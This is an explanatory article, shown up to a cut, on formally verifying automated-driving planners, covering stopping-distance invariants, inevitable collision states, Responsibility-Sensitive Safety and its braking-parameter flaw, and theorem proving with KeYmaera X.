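# Formal verification of driving planners: what a safety proof guarantees, and under which assumptions

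## What does it mean to prove that a driving planner is safe?

Formally verifying a driving planner means proving mathematically that an automated car's decisions keep to stated constraints in every situation that a mathematical model allows. The planner is the software that chooses the car's manoeuvre and trajectory (a path with a time attached to each point) over the next few seconds. Formal verification is older than automated driving. Computer scientists first used it to check digital circuits and computer programs, according to *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023).

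An automated car works in three stages, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call sense, plan and act. The sensing stage builds a picture of the surroundings from cameras and other sensors, the planner decides what to do, and the acting stage turns that decision into commands for steering, engine and brakes. A proof about the planner therefore concerns only some of the ways a car can crash. *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?* (Fraichard, 2014) sorts the causes of collisions into hardware failures, software bugs, perceptual errors and reasoning errors, and planner verification mainly addresses reasoning errors.

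Planners are broadly either rule-based or learned. A rule-based planner follows explicit rules or an optimisation that engineers wrote. For example, the dynamic window algorithm, a standard method for wheeled robots, lists the combinations of speed and turning rate that the vehicle could reach in the next moment. It discards those from which the vehicle could not stop before the nearest obstacle, then picks the remaining one that makes the most progress. A learned planner replaces such rules with a neural network trained on driving data. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights, and no line of the program contains the stopping condition that a prover would want to reason about. A safety theorem can make the same claim about both kinds of planner, but the work of proving it is very different.

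### What a proof adds to a test

A test covers one situation with specific numerical values. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports how Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, dealt with a stopped vehicle partly blocking its lane in 84 designed cases, each run three times. None of the 252 runs ended in contact, so the system passed. But in 28 of the cases it drove past the obstruction without stopping, once with only 24 centimetres to spare. The results don't show whether it would have avoided a vehicle standing slightly further into the lane. Running more cases would narrow the gaps between tested situations but not eliminate them.

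A proof uses symbols in place of specific numbers. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) contrasts a test at a top speed of 2 metres per second with a theorem about every speed up to any maximum V. The paper points out that testing and simulation can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain, whereas a proof covers all executions of the model, even when there are infinitely many. It also notes that verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic".

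In *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) compare the methods and find the same trade-off. They rate formal methods highest for coverage of possible scenarios and lowest for realism, and road tests the opposite. These ratings, on a scale of 0 to 10, are their own judgement, not measurements. Road tests also require billions of miles to establish a very low fatality rate by statistics alone.

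Coverage for an automated car is measured against its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer designs the system to drive. Zhao and colleagues note that neither road tests nor simulation can fully cover even a small ODD. They suggest measuring progress as the number of tests with a safe result divided by the minimum number the ODD requires, but this assumes agreement on how much of the domain a single test represents, which they call optimistic. A proof doesn't depend on counting tests, but it does require translating the ODD into the bounds used by the model. A description such as "urban roads in dry weather, up to 50 km/h" has to be turned into a highest speed, a weakest braking force and a longest reaction delay. The theorem applies throughout the ODD only if those bounds hold on every street and every day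 that fits the description.

### A theorem about a car and an obstacle

Every result in this field is a conditional guarantee: if the model M describes how things move and the assumptions A hold, then the constraint G holds at all times. The full set of constraints is called the specification. Mitsch and colleagues write the guarantee as F → [α]G, where F is a condition on the starting state, α is a small program that describes both the controller and the physics, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run".

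In formal methods, a "safety specification" is any requirement that some undesired thing never happens. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example "stay in lane for all times", even though leaving the lane is acceptable when a driver prepares to turn left. A proof that a planner satisfies its safety specification may therefore show nothing about whether it avoids crashes.

Suppose a car is on a straight road with a stationary obstacle ahead. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) uses a similarly simple model, in which the distance d to the obstacle shrinks at the car's speed v, and v changes at the chosen acceleration. Suppose also that the planner can choose a new acceleration at least once every r seconds, that the car can accelerate at up to a, and that its brakes can slow it at a rate of at least b. The constraint G is that d stays above zero.

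That constraint is too weak to carry its own proof. A car one metre from a wall at 20 metres per second satisfies it, and will violate it a twentieth of a second later. The prover needs an invariant, a condition that stays true under every step the system can take once it is true. Mitsch and colleagues use the stopping distance:

d > v²/(2b)

The proof then goes by cases. At the start the car stands still somewhere short of the obstacle, so its stopping distance is zero and the invariant holds. While the car brakes at b, every metre it travels takes one metre off the gap and one metre off the remaining stopping distance, so the inequality survives. The dangerous case is acceleration. The planner may choose it only when

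d > v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(a·r²/2 + r·v)

where the added term is the ground that the car covers during the delay r at full acceleration, plus the extra braking distance that the gained speed will cost. With v at 20 metres per second, b at 6 and a at 2 metres per second squared, and r at half a second, the threshold comes to 47 metres. Whoever accelerates beyond that threshold still satisfies the invariant r seconds later, when the planner chooses again. No further kind of step exists in the model. The invariant therefore holds forever, and since a stopping distance is never negative, d never reaches zero.

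This argument holds however the planner chooses among the permitted actions, so a neural network could make the choice, provided something enforces the test. The pattern also extends to a moving car ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a machine-checked proof about following distances, uses the invariant that the rear car's latest stopping point lies behind the front car's earliest one.

Real vehicles steer, and the exact set of places that one could reach along every possible curve is awkward to compute. Provers replace this reachable set with an over-approximation, a simpler set that certainly contains it. Mitsch and colleagues draw a square around the robot and prove that it cannot leave the square within the time considered. If the square is clear, so is every curve inside it. The cost is caution, because the planner will sometimes brake for an obstacle that the true path would have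 missed. What the over-approximation preserves is soundness: a verification method is sound if everything it proves is true of the model. (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use "sound" differently, for a formal rule that agrees with how people interpret the law.)

A sound proof does not show that the model matches the road. Suppose the surface is slippery and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, while the theorem assumes 6. With just over 47 metres to go, the rule permits the planner to accelerate for half a second. If it does so and then brakes as hard as it can, the car hits the obstacle at almost 15 metres per second. This does not contradict the theorem, because the car no longer meets its assumptions.

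### Why no planner can exclude every crash

With a stationary obstacle, all the danger comes from the car's own motion. When other drivers are present, their motion matters too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. They consider a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. Whatever that car does, the surrounding cars can still drive into it. Absolute safety therefore cannot be guaranteed without assumptions about how those cars behave.

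According to the paper, every highway with more than two lanes leads to such positions, so banning the planner from them would amount to "staying in the parking lot". Even there, another driver can run into the parked car. The problem also arises in practice. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) records a collision in which a driver ran a red light while one of the company's automated cars was crossing the intersection on green.

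Fraichard reaches the same conclusion by a different route, using a concept that he and Asama had introduced a decade earlier in *Inevitable collision states* (2004). An inevitable collision state is one from which a collision eventually occurs no matter what trajectory the vehicle follows. In symbols, a state s is inevitable if for every trajectory π there is a time t at which π(s, t) is a collision. Steven LaValle's textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle heading for a large wall at 100 km/h from two metres away, which has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid it. At low speed these states are nearly the same as the collision states themselves, but their number grows dramatically as speed rises. Whether a crash is still avoidable can also matter in law. Zhao and colleagues argue that the provisions on unavoidable damage in a 2021 amendment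 to the German Road Traffic Act require a formal way to decide the question.

A vehicle can be trapped by several obstacles together even if it could have avoided each one alone. Fraichard illustrates this with a robot in a trash compactor, where dodging one moving plate leaves the robot no time to dodge the next. On a road, a driver might be able to avoid the truck ahead by braking or the van behind by accelerating, but not both at once.

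A planner that always stayed out of inevitable collision states would never crash. To do so, it needs a model of what everyone else will do, and Fraichard shows that each available kind of model fails. If the model predicts a single future for each road user, the guarantee is void as soon as somebody departs from the prediction. A model that covers every possible future solves that problem, but the reachable sets keep growing. A pedestrian who can move at 2 metres per second could be anywhere within 20 metres after ten seconds, and eventually anywhere at all. Every state then counts as an inevitable collision state, and the planner finds no permissible motion. A probabilistic model permits motion again but gives up the strict guarantee. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues accept a certain collision probability because a robot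 that avoided all inevitable collision states in a crowd had to stop and wait too often.

Fraichard prefers to keep the strictness and shrink the claim: "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing."

### What can be guaranteed instead

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never helps cause an accident and that also compensates for reasonable mistakes by others. They base this aim on the duty of care in tort law and turn it into formulas with their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules. Crashes then happen only when somebody else behaves worse than the formulas treat as reasonable.

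Much then depends on how fault is defined, and definitions differ. Researchers who score planners in simulation have to write theirs down. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) counts every contact with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, against the ego vehicle (the automated car being evaluated). *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark for learned driving models, excuses the ego vehicle whenever it is stationary. As these rules are worded, if a cyclist rides into a stationary ego vehicle, the car is at fault under the first rule but not the second. These are scoring conventions, but anyone who wants to prove that a planner never causes a crash also has to choose a definition of fault.

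**Legal safety**, as defined in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020), means that the ego vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Mehdipour and colleagues trace the concept to work by Vanholme and others in 2013. Assuming that others obey the rules makes the reachable sets much smaller, since an oncoming car will not swerve across the centre line. However, a proof of legal safety does not cover crashes with someone who breaks the rules, such as a drunk driver or a car on the wrong side of the road, so the red-light collision would not be a counterexample.

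**Standstill safety.** The property that sounds weakest requires only that the ego vehicle be stationary if a collision happens. Both Fraichard and Mitsch and colleagues call it passive safety, while *REFINE* (2022), which describes a method for designing safe trajectories, calls it being not at fault. Proving it needs few assumptions about other road users. Fraichard explains that the planner only has to avoid states from which the vehicle would hit something before it could brake to a halt. Braking takes a few seconds, which is too short for the reachable sets of other road users to fill the whole road. Mitsch and colleagues assume only that moving obstacles have a top speed V.

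This property does not rule out crashes in which somebody drives into the stationary car, even if the car set up the crash by stopping in a dangerous place. Mitsch and colleagues remark that a passively safe robot may still "go kamikaze" in this way, and *Reachability-based Trajectory Design via Exact Formulation of Implicit Neural Signed Distance Functions* (2024), which uses the same definition as *REFINE*, concedes that stopping may itself be unsafe. A stricter variant, passive friendly safety, also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop, under the further assumptions that they can brake at some minimum rate b′ and react within some time τ. If they have enough room and still fail to stop, they are responsible for the collision.

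Each step increases the gap that Mitsch and colleagues require before the robot may accelerate. The last column continues the example above, with obstacles that can move at 15 metres per second, brake at 6 metres per second squared and react within one second.

| Property | Required gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No collision with stationary obstacles | v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(a·r²/2 + r·v) | 47 m |
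| Standstill safety among moving obstacles | the same, plus V·(r + (v + a·r)/b) | 107 m |
| Passive friendly safety | the same again, plus V²/(2b′) + τ·V | 141 m |

A car that had to stay 107 metres from everything able to move at 54 km/h could hardly use a city street. Assumptions about lanes and traffic rules reduce this distance, but a planner that relies on them risks a collision when people ignore the lanes or rules.

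Neither legal safety nor standstill safety implies the other. Legal safety permits the red-light collision, in which the automated car was moving when the other driver hit it. Standstill safety would have required the planner to stop the car before the other vehicle arrived, unless that vehicle exceeded the assumed top speed. Conversely, a planner that stops abruptly in front of a law-abiding driver who has no room left to stop can satisfy standstill safety but violate legal safety. With either property, as with RSS, no collisions would occur within the model if everyone complied. For standstill safety, this is because a collision needs at least one moving party, and no compliant party is moving when it collides.

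### The parked car

A car that stands still satisfies the definition in *REFINE* and most other safety constraints, so a planner that never releases the brake is easy to verify. Mitsch and colleagues mention this trivial controller ("just never move") and its opposite, which heads for the goal at full speed and ignores all obstacles. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) describes a less obvious case, in which false detections could trap a vehicle in an endless sequence of braking and reversing, making it "functionally useless, but never unsafe" within the operating environment the paper considers.

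Progress must be proved separately, as a liveness property, which states that something good eventually happens. Mitsch and colleagues prove one for a robot that drives along a straight line, with no obstacles, to a waypoint. Even this simple case requires a cap on the approach speed, low enough for the robot to stop inside the goal region. They prove that every run of the model stops before overshooting the goal and that at least one run reaches it. This means the robot can reach the goal while following the safety rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will.

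Other road users make liveness harder still. An obstacle could move to block each new route as soon as the planner found it, so a proof has to assume that nobody obstructs the robot forever. When safety and liveness conflict, designers usually prioritize safety. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) studies a car that has to cross several lanes to pull over. If the surrounding cars change speed, a fallback controller takes over, avoiding the collision but abandoning the attempt to reach the stopping place. That proof also depends heavily on the assumption that the other vehicles do not cause a collision from behind.

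Most of the formal work on driving that Mehdipour and colleagues surveyed specifies only safety, so permissiveness, meaning how freely a car can still drive while it respects its constraints, has to be checked by experiment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead make permissiveness a design requirement. They consider a rule that lets a car change lanes only into a gap so large that nobody else has to adjust. They accept this as a valid reading of the duty to be careful, but reject it because a car that followed it would block traffic in most countries.

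## How can one distance rule cover infinitely many traffic situations?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety turns the duty of care into distances that a car can check at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who developed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, start from five rules of careful driving:

1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, even when it is yours.
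4. Take extra care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another one.

A word like "recklessly" is too vague for a proof, so RSS gives its rules a numerical meaning, usually a minimum distance and how a car must react when the gap becomes too short. The planner compares the present gap with a number computed from the present speeds, so it doesn't have to foresee everything that might happen next. The hard part is choosing distances and reactions so that obeying them now cannot lead to a crash later. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to rule out "butterfly effects", in which a harmless-looking action leads much later to an accident that is the car's own fault.

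### The gap to the car ahead

On a single-lane road where nobody reverses, the worst case is easy to describe. The front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating, and the rear car starts to brake only after a delay. RSS requires the gap to be larger than

d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)}

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
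| v_r | speed of the rear car | 30 m/s |
| v_f | speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| ρ | response time before the rear car starts to brake | 0.5 s |
| a | strongest acceleration of the rear car during that time | 3 m/s² |
| b_min | weakest braking that the rear car will then apply | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | strongest braking that the rear car must expect from the front car | 8 m/s² |

In this example the rear car covers 15.4 metres during the response time and speeds up to 31.5 metres per second. From that speed it needs another 124 metres to stop. The front car brakes twice as hard and stops within 56.3 metres. The rear car must therefore begin about 83 metres behind. (The "max" only prevents the formula from giving a negative distance when the front car is much faster.)

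If the rear car had to treat the front car as stationary, the gap would be 139 metres. But even 83 metres is a lot, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that drivers at this speed commonly keep much less than 45 metres. If the rear car could also guarantee braking at 8 metres per second squared, 21 metres would be enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave these values to regulators.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so the proof must also show that they cannot collide before then. If the front car is faster at first, the gap initially grows. But the front car loses speed more quickly, so once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops, and the gap only shrinks. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, and d_min prevents a collision at both points. This step assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max.

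### From one braking manoeuvre to a whole journey

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is too short, and the rear car must then follow a proper response. For the first ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too short, it must not move off.

The proof that such a car never hits the one ahead is an induction over time. The rules let the rear car first set off only with a safe gap. If the gap stays safe forever, the cars never collide, because they would have to come too close first. Otherwise, the proper response starts at the first moment the gap becomes too short, and by the definition of d_min no collision can happen while it lasts. The response ends either with a safe gap or with the car at a standstill, and a stopped car sets off again only once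 the gap is safe. Either way, the car is back in its starting situation, and the same reasoning applies again.

The proof covers any number of episodes and any behaviour of the front car, provided the front car never reverses and never brakes harder than b_max. It may brake, release the brakes and brake again, because every such pattern leaves it further ahead than constant braking at b_max would. As with the stationary obstacle, the planner can make its choices in any way, provided its own car responds properly.

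### One pair at a time

If a planner on a motorway considered twenty nearby cars jointly, with three options for each, it would face about 3.5 billion combinations. RSS checks each car separately, so it needs only twenty checks. Each check puts an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a star-shape calculation because it considers only the lines from the ego vehicle to each other road user.

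One distance rule can cover infinitely many traffic situations because the RSS definitions never give a car contradictory duties. The paper considers what would happen if RSS also required a car to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind. If the car ahead braked at the same moment, the car in the middle would have to accelerate and brake at once. RSS avoids this conflict because a car's only duty to the one behind it is to brake no harder than b_max. A car in a queue must therefore brake at 4 metres per second squared or more for the car ahead and at no more than 8 for the car behind, and it can always do both.

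A driver caught between a braking truck and a fast van, as in the earlier discussion of inevitable collision states, still cannot avoid a collision if the van does not slow down. RSS makes the van's driver responsible for preventing that situation.

### Bends, lane changes and junctions

RSS handles curved roads by changing coordinates. It describes the centre of a lane as a chain of straight lines and arcs, then locates each car by its distance along the lane and its sideways offset from the centre, with the offset measured as a fraction of the lane's width. Every lane is straight in these coordinates. A car that follows the edge of a widening lane does not count as moving sideways, even though it is moving away from the centre.

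When two cars drive towards each other in the same lane, both have a duty to brake. The safe gap is the sum of their stopping distances, including the distance each covers during its response time. With the numbers in the table, two cars each travelling at 30 metres per second would need a gap of 279 metres.

RSS defines a second safe distance for sideways movement. It assumes that both cars drift towards each other during the response time, with limited sideways acceleration, and then brake sideways until the drift stops. A small margin μ must still remain between them. RSS also ignores small sideways fluctuations, because no driver can hold a perfectly straight line.

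Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS defines a situation as dangerous only when both distances are too short. The cars must respond in whichever direction became unsafe last. If one car follows another in its lane, the sideways distance is already too short, so the rear car has to brake when the lengthwise distance also becomes too short. If two cars travel side by side, the one that drifts towards the other has to stop drifting. Cutting in is therefore reckless when the gap is too short, because the driver who cuts in has failed to respond properly, and the driver behind is not responsible for the crash.

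The fifth rule also requires the ego vehicle to take evasive action when another driver responds improperly, if it can find a manoeuvre that avoids the collision without violating a duty to anyone else. To plan the manoeuvre, the vehicle assumes that the other driver will keep accelerating or braking at the current rate. This prediction may be wrong, but the main proof does not depend on it, because an evasive manoeuvre must still satisfy all the basic duties.

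At junctions there is no common lane along which to say who is in front. RSS instead considers the two routes that cross and which of them has priority. It accepts a lengthwise distance as safe in any of these cases:

- The car without priority can still stop before it enters the other route.
- One car is ahead of the other on the way to the crossing, and the car behind can stay behind even if the leader brakes hard.
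- The two cars cannot occupy the crossing point at the same time, whatever they do within the allowed limits.

A green light gives a route priority, but drivers on that route must still avoid collisions when they can. If a car that entered on red is stuck in the middle of the junction, a driver with a green light and enough room to stop must brake.

### Pedestrians and hidden road users

RSS treats pedestrians the same way as cars, but with different limits and routes. A person standing in a residential street might step in any direction, so RSS includes a straight route in every direction. If the person needs half a second to respond and can speed up or slow down at 2 metres per second squared, the formula gives a circle with a radius of 50 centimetres. A car must be able to stop before it enters that circle. For somebody running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 metres,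 although the same formula and limits yield about 5.

Priority matters here too. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, a car with a green light may pass at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop and is hit, RSS does not hold the car responsible, so even a fatal crash of this kind would not violate the theorem.

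Hidden road users are harder to handle, because a car cannot respond to a danger it cannot see. A driver joining a main road from behind a building could never pull out if they assumed the worst, since a car out of sight could always be going fast enough to cause a collision. RSS lets the planner assume that hidden road users stay within reasonable speed limits, including limits on sideways speed. A car passing a parked bus therefore need not allow for another vehicle pulling out at high speed from in front of the bus.

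A planner may also assume that the car ahead is responding properly to anything it hides from view. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle. The car behind may have no time to stop and no room to swerve. Under RSS, the following driver is not responsible, because he was entitled to assume that the car ahead had kept its distance. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not involved in the collision. They concede that it isn't clear whom to blame.

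If everybody complies, however, the paper claims that no collisions happen even when road users cannot all see one another, a result it calls "utopia". The proof is by induction on the distance between two road users. According to the proof, anything that hides them from each other must be a third road user, who is closer to each of them than they are to each other and responds properly to both. The printed proof does not discuss buildings, although a building is the paper's first example of an obstruction. The assumed speed limits are meant to cover that case, but an exact proof would have to include it.

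### When the rear car has the better brakes

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a case in which the following-distance formula itself gives too short a distance. The condition that b_min is smaller than b_max appears in passing in the original proof, but not in the definition of the safe distance or the statement of the formula. Without this condition, the rear car can catch up with the front car while both are braking, even though the calculation has the rear car pass through the front car and end up stopped behind it.

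Suppose the rear car travels at 30 metres per second and the front car at 20. The response time is half a second, during which the rear car does not accelerate. The rear car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at only 4 from the start. The formula gives

15 + 30²/(2·8) − 20²/(2·4) = 15 + 56.25 − 50 = 21.25 metres.

During the response time, the rear car covers 15 metres and the front car 9.5, so the gap shrinks by 5.5 metres. The front car has by then slowed to 18 metres per second, and the rear car is closing at 12. The rear car brakes harder, which reduces the closing speed by 4 metres per second every second. The speeds match after three seconds, during which the gap shrinks by another 18 metres. The rear car therefore needs a starting gap of 23.5 metres. If it starts with only 21.25, it hits the front car about two seconds after it begins to brake, at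 a relative speed of roughly 4 metres per second.

The correction is to also calculate this second distance and use the larger of the two. Koopman and colleagues apply this correction when the rear car is still faster at the end of the response time and can brake better than the front car. The same problem arises when both cars start at the same speed. At 30 metres per second, with the same brakes and response time, the original formula gives a minimum gap of zero, but the rear car needs one metre.

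The danger comes from the numbers entered into the formula; a car with better brakes than its planner assumes is not at risk. If the planner in the example had used 4 for its own braking and 8 for the front car's, it would have kept a distance of 102.5 metres. But there are good reasons to enter more accurate values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher b_min for automated cars, because they can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. A developer might also want a lower b_max behind a heavily loaded lorry, to avoid leaving an unnecessarily large gap. Together, these adjustments could break the condition the proof depends on.

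### Rebuilding RSS in formal logic

A mistake of this kind is easy to miss in a proof written for human readers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) raises the related objection that nobody can systematically derive the consequences of RSS's rules, because RSS does not state them in a formal logic. The paper restates the rules in deontic logic, which is used to reason about obligations and permissions.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives RSS a cleaner structure, in which each rule pairs a condition that the car can check immediately with a proper response. A rule is safe if starting the response while the condition is true never causes a collision. Hasuo treats everything the proof needs from other drivers as an assumption and everything the ego vehicle owes them as a guarantee. He makes the requirement that b_min be smaller than b_max an explicit assumption, which he calls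 "crucial". He also separates the safety theorem from the argument that the ego vehicle behaved responsibly. That argument remains informal because the five rules are informal.

Hasuo and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, then built a logic for deriving such rules. They call it dFHL. It extends Floyd–Hoare logic, a classic method for proving computer programs correct, with the differential equations that describe motion. Its statements have the form

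[P] α [Q] : S

which means that if P is true when the program α starts, α will finish, Q will be true at the end, and S will be true throughout. For RSS, P is the condition on the distance, α is the proper response and S is the absence of collisions. Q can describe a goal, such as having stopped at a particular place, so a rule can guarantee that the car gets somewhere as well as that it hits nobody.

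The logic also lets provers combine proofs about successive manoeuvres into one proof about the whole sequence, if each manoeuvre ends in the condition that the next one requires. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* describes how the group used this approach to derive a rule for pulling over, by splitting the scenario into simpler ones.

Junctions produce many more cases, because either car may arrive first and each may react to the other. In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023), Haydon, Bondu and colleagues had a computer derive the safety condition for a car that turns across the path of an oncoming one. Their algorithm starts from the possible final situations, marks as unsafe those in which both cars occupy the crossing area, and works backwards to find what must be true at the start. With a few hints from the user,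 this took a couple of minutes.

They then simulated 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds, with eight behaviours of the oncoming car for each. None of the 2,296 combinations that satisfied the condition led to a collision. Of the 620 that didn't satisfy it, 558 led to a collision with at least one of the eight behaviours. The condition was therefore needlessly strict for at most 62 combinations, and perhaps fewer, because the oncoming car might have caused a crash by behaving in a way they didn't simulate. These results are evidence that the condition isn't overcautious. They provide little evidence about real junctions, because the simulated drivers followed the assumptions of the proof. The result also covers only two cars and only one response, braking as hard as possible.

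*Slow Down, Move Over*, by a different group, checks the original distance formulas with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about systems combining software and physical motion. The paper covers cars travelling in the same direction and cars approaching each other, and its starting conditions again include b_min being smaller than b_max. It also proves that the formulas give the smallest safe distances, because with any shorter gap some permitted behaviour leads to a collision. Letting cars drive closer together therefore requires changing the assumptions or allowing other responses, such as swerving. The paper leaves sideways movement to future research. The lengthwise proof does not carry over directly, because a car has to stop before it can reverse but can drift left and then right without a pause.

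### What is still missing

RSS is a family of rules, and a car needs the right one for each type of situation. Haydon and colleagues cite a test in the driving simulator CARLA in which an autopilot behaved dangerously at a junction even though a published RSS software library was supervising it. They explain that the library was essentially applying the rule for following another car, which does not cover crossing traffic.

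The largest gap Hasuo identifies is the lack of a complete set of rules. Someone has to formulate and prove a rule for each driving scenario, and the number of scenarios is huge. Until the set is complete, he suggests using the rules where they apply and relying on best-effort planning elsewhere. He also calls for software to help people derive and check the rules, less restrictive rules that account for turn signals and local driving habits, and ways to handle perception errors.

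Hasuo argues that proving a rule is worth the effort because the rule remains valid for decades. The mathematics does remain valid, but the braking example shows that engineers can end up using a formula without the conditions it depends on, so they need to preserve those conditions as carefully as the formula.

### Relying on other people's common sense

Pek and Althoff, whose own work aims at legal safety, criticise RSS for relying on the common sense of other road users. This objection is stronger for hidden road users than for following distances, where RSS assumes only that the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than a stated limit. With hidden road users, the planner assumes that they approach at a reasonable speed and have responded properly to others it cannot see. The law does not give numbers for most of these limits.

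Every proof about driving among other people has to assume limits on what those people may do, including proofs of legal safety and standstill safety. Legal safety relies on traffic rules, which have the advantage of being already written into law and binding on drivers, but they leave much open. The law also includes a duty of care, and a planner that relies only on explicit traffic rules still needs a figure for how hard the car ahead might brake.

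## How is a rule-based planner proved correct before it drives?

The proofs of RSS show that a rule is safe if a car follows it. To show that a particular planner follows such a rule, engineers have to reason about the planner's decision logic and eventually its code. They can do this before the car drives by using theorem proving or model checking. In theorem proving, they write an argument that covers every behaviour of a model at once, and a computer checks each step. In model checking, a computer searches the model for a behaviour that violates the specification. If it finds one, it returns the sequence of events that led to the violation, called a counterexample.

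### The car and its controller as one program

KeYmaera X, the theorem prover behind the machine-checked distance formulas, needs the car and its controller in a single formal text. This text is a hybrid program, which combines the discrete decisions of software with differential equations for continuous motion. It uses only a few kinds of statement:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | give x the value of e |
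| x := ∗ | give x any value at all |
| ?P | continue if P is true, otherwise discard this run |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | let x follow the equation for any length of time while Q stays true |
| α ∪ β | run either α or β |
| α; β | run α, then β |
| α∗ | repeat α any number of times |

*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) verifies a feature that drives within one lane. A nominal controller, which may use any algorithm, proposes an acceleration. A much simpler safety controller either passes the proposal on or replaces it with full braking. Only the safety controller needs a proof. Another module supplies a critical position, such as a stop line, and the highest speed allowed there, which is zero in the simplest model.

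The hybrid program repeats three steps:

1. The environment chooses any critical position that the car can still stop before, and the nominal controller proposes any acceleration within its limits.
2. The safety controller accepts the proposal if the distance to the critical position is at least vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b). Otherwise it brakes at b.
3. The car moves at the chosen acceleration for at most T seconds, and never backwards.

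Here v is the car's speed, a is the strongest acceleration that the nominal controller may request, and b is full braking. Rearranging the formula gives the threshold that Mitsch and colleagues use for a stationary obstacle.

The invariant is that the remaining distance is at least the braking distance, v²/(2b). KeYmaera X requires proofs that the starting conditions imply the invariant, that one pass through the three steps preserves it, and that it implies the safety constraint. The last proof is short. At or beyond the critical position, the remaining distance is zero or negative, so by the invariant v²/(2b) must be zero and the car is standing still.

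As with the stationary obstacle, one proof covers all values of the parameters and every nominal controller that stays within its limits.

### A gentle stop that ends past the line

This first model is conservative because it allows for full acceleration during the next cycle even when the nominal controller has requested braking. A more permissive safety controller would calculate with the requested acceleration instead, but simply replacing a with that value in the formula is unsafe.

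Suppose the cycle lasts one second, full braking is 8 metres per second squared, and the car is moving at 1 metre per second with 10 centimetres left before a stop line. The nominal controller requests gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared. The car would stop after half a second and 25 centimetres, which is 15 centimetres past the line. But the formula applies the braking for the full second, as if the car rolled back to where it started after stopping. The formula therefore gives a required distance of about 6 centimetres, and the safety controller accepts the request.

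Selvaraj and colleagues correct this by adding a separate case for a car that stops during the cycle. They also show how a small modelling choice can hide the error. If the program checks the car only after exactly T seconds, KeYmaera X accepts a proof that uses the wrong formula. The car in the example stops before the second is over and cannot reverse, so it cannot brake at a constant rate for the whole second, and the model discards that run. The proof is sound, but the model leaves out the dangerous behaviour.

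Theorem proving can also compare how permissive two designs are. Selvaraj and colleagues proved that the corrected permissive controller never needs to intervene at a greater distance than the cautious one, for any speed and parameters.

The proof holds only if the rest of the car meets certain conditions. A car travelling at 100 km/h with maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared needs 77 metres to stop. The module that supplies the critical position must therefore never report one closer than that, and an obstacle that first appears at 50 metres violates the assumption. Selvaraj and colleagues turn such assumptions into written requirements for each module and into limits on the ODD. For example, the proof assumes that the car never moves backwards, so the ODD must exclude steep, slippery roads on which it might slide.

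Their model also assumes that the car follows each acceleration request exactly. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer relax a similar assumption by adding an arbitrary disturbance within fixed bounds. If the disturbance can reduce braking by up to d, the stopping distance becomes v²/(2(b − d)). A disturbance of 1 metre per second squared increases the stopping distance from 77 metres to 96.

### A planner verified down to its arithmetic

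These proofs treat speeds and distances as exact real numbers, but a computer rounds them, and a rounding error could make a gap look slightly longer than it is. In *A Formally Verified Motion Planner for Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi, Immler and colleagues aimed to rule this out. They used Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose theorem prover, to verify the planning algorithm itself instead of a safety controller placed after it.

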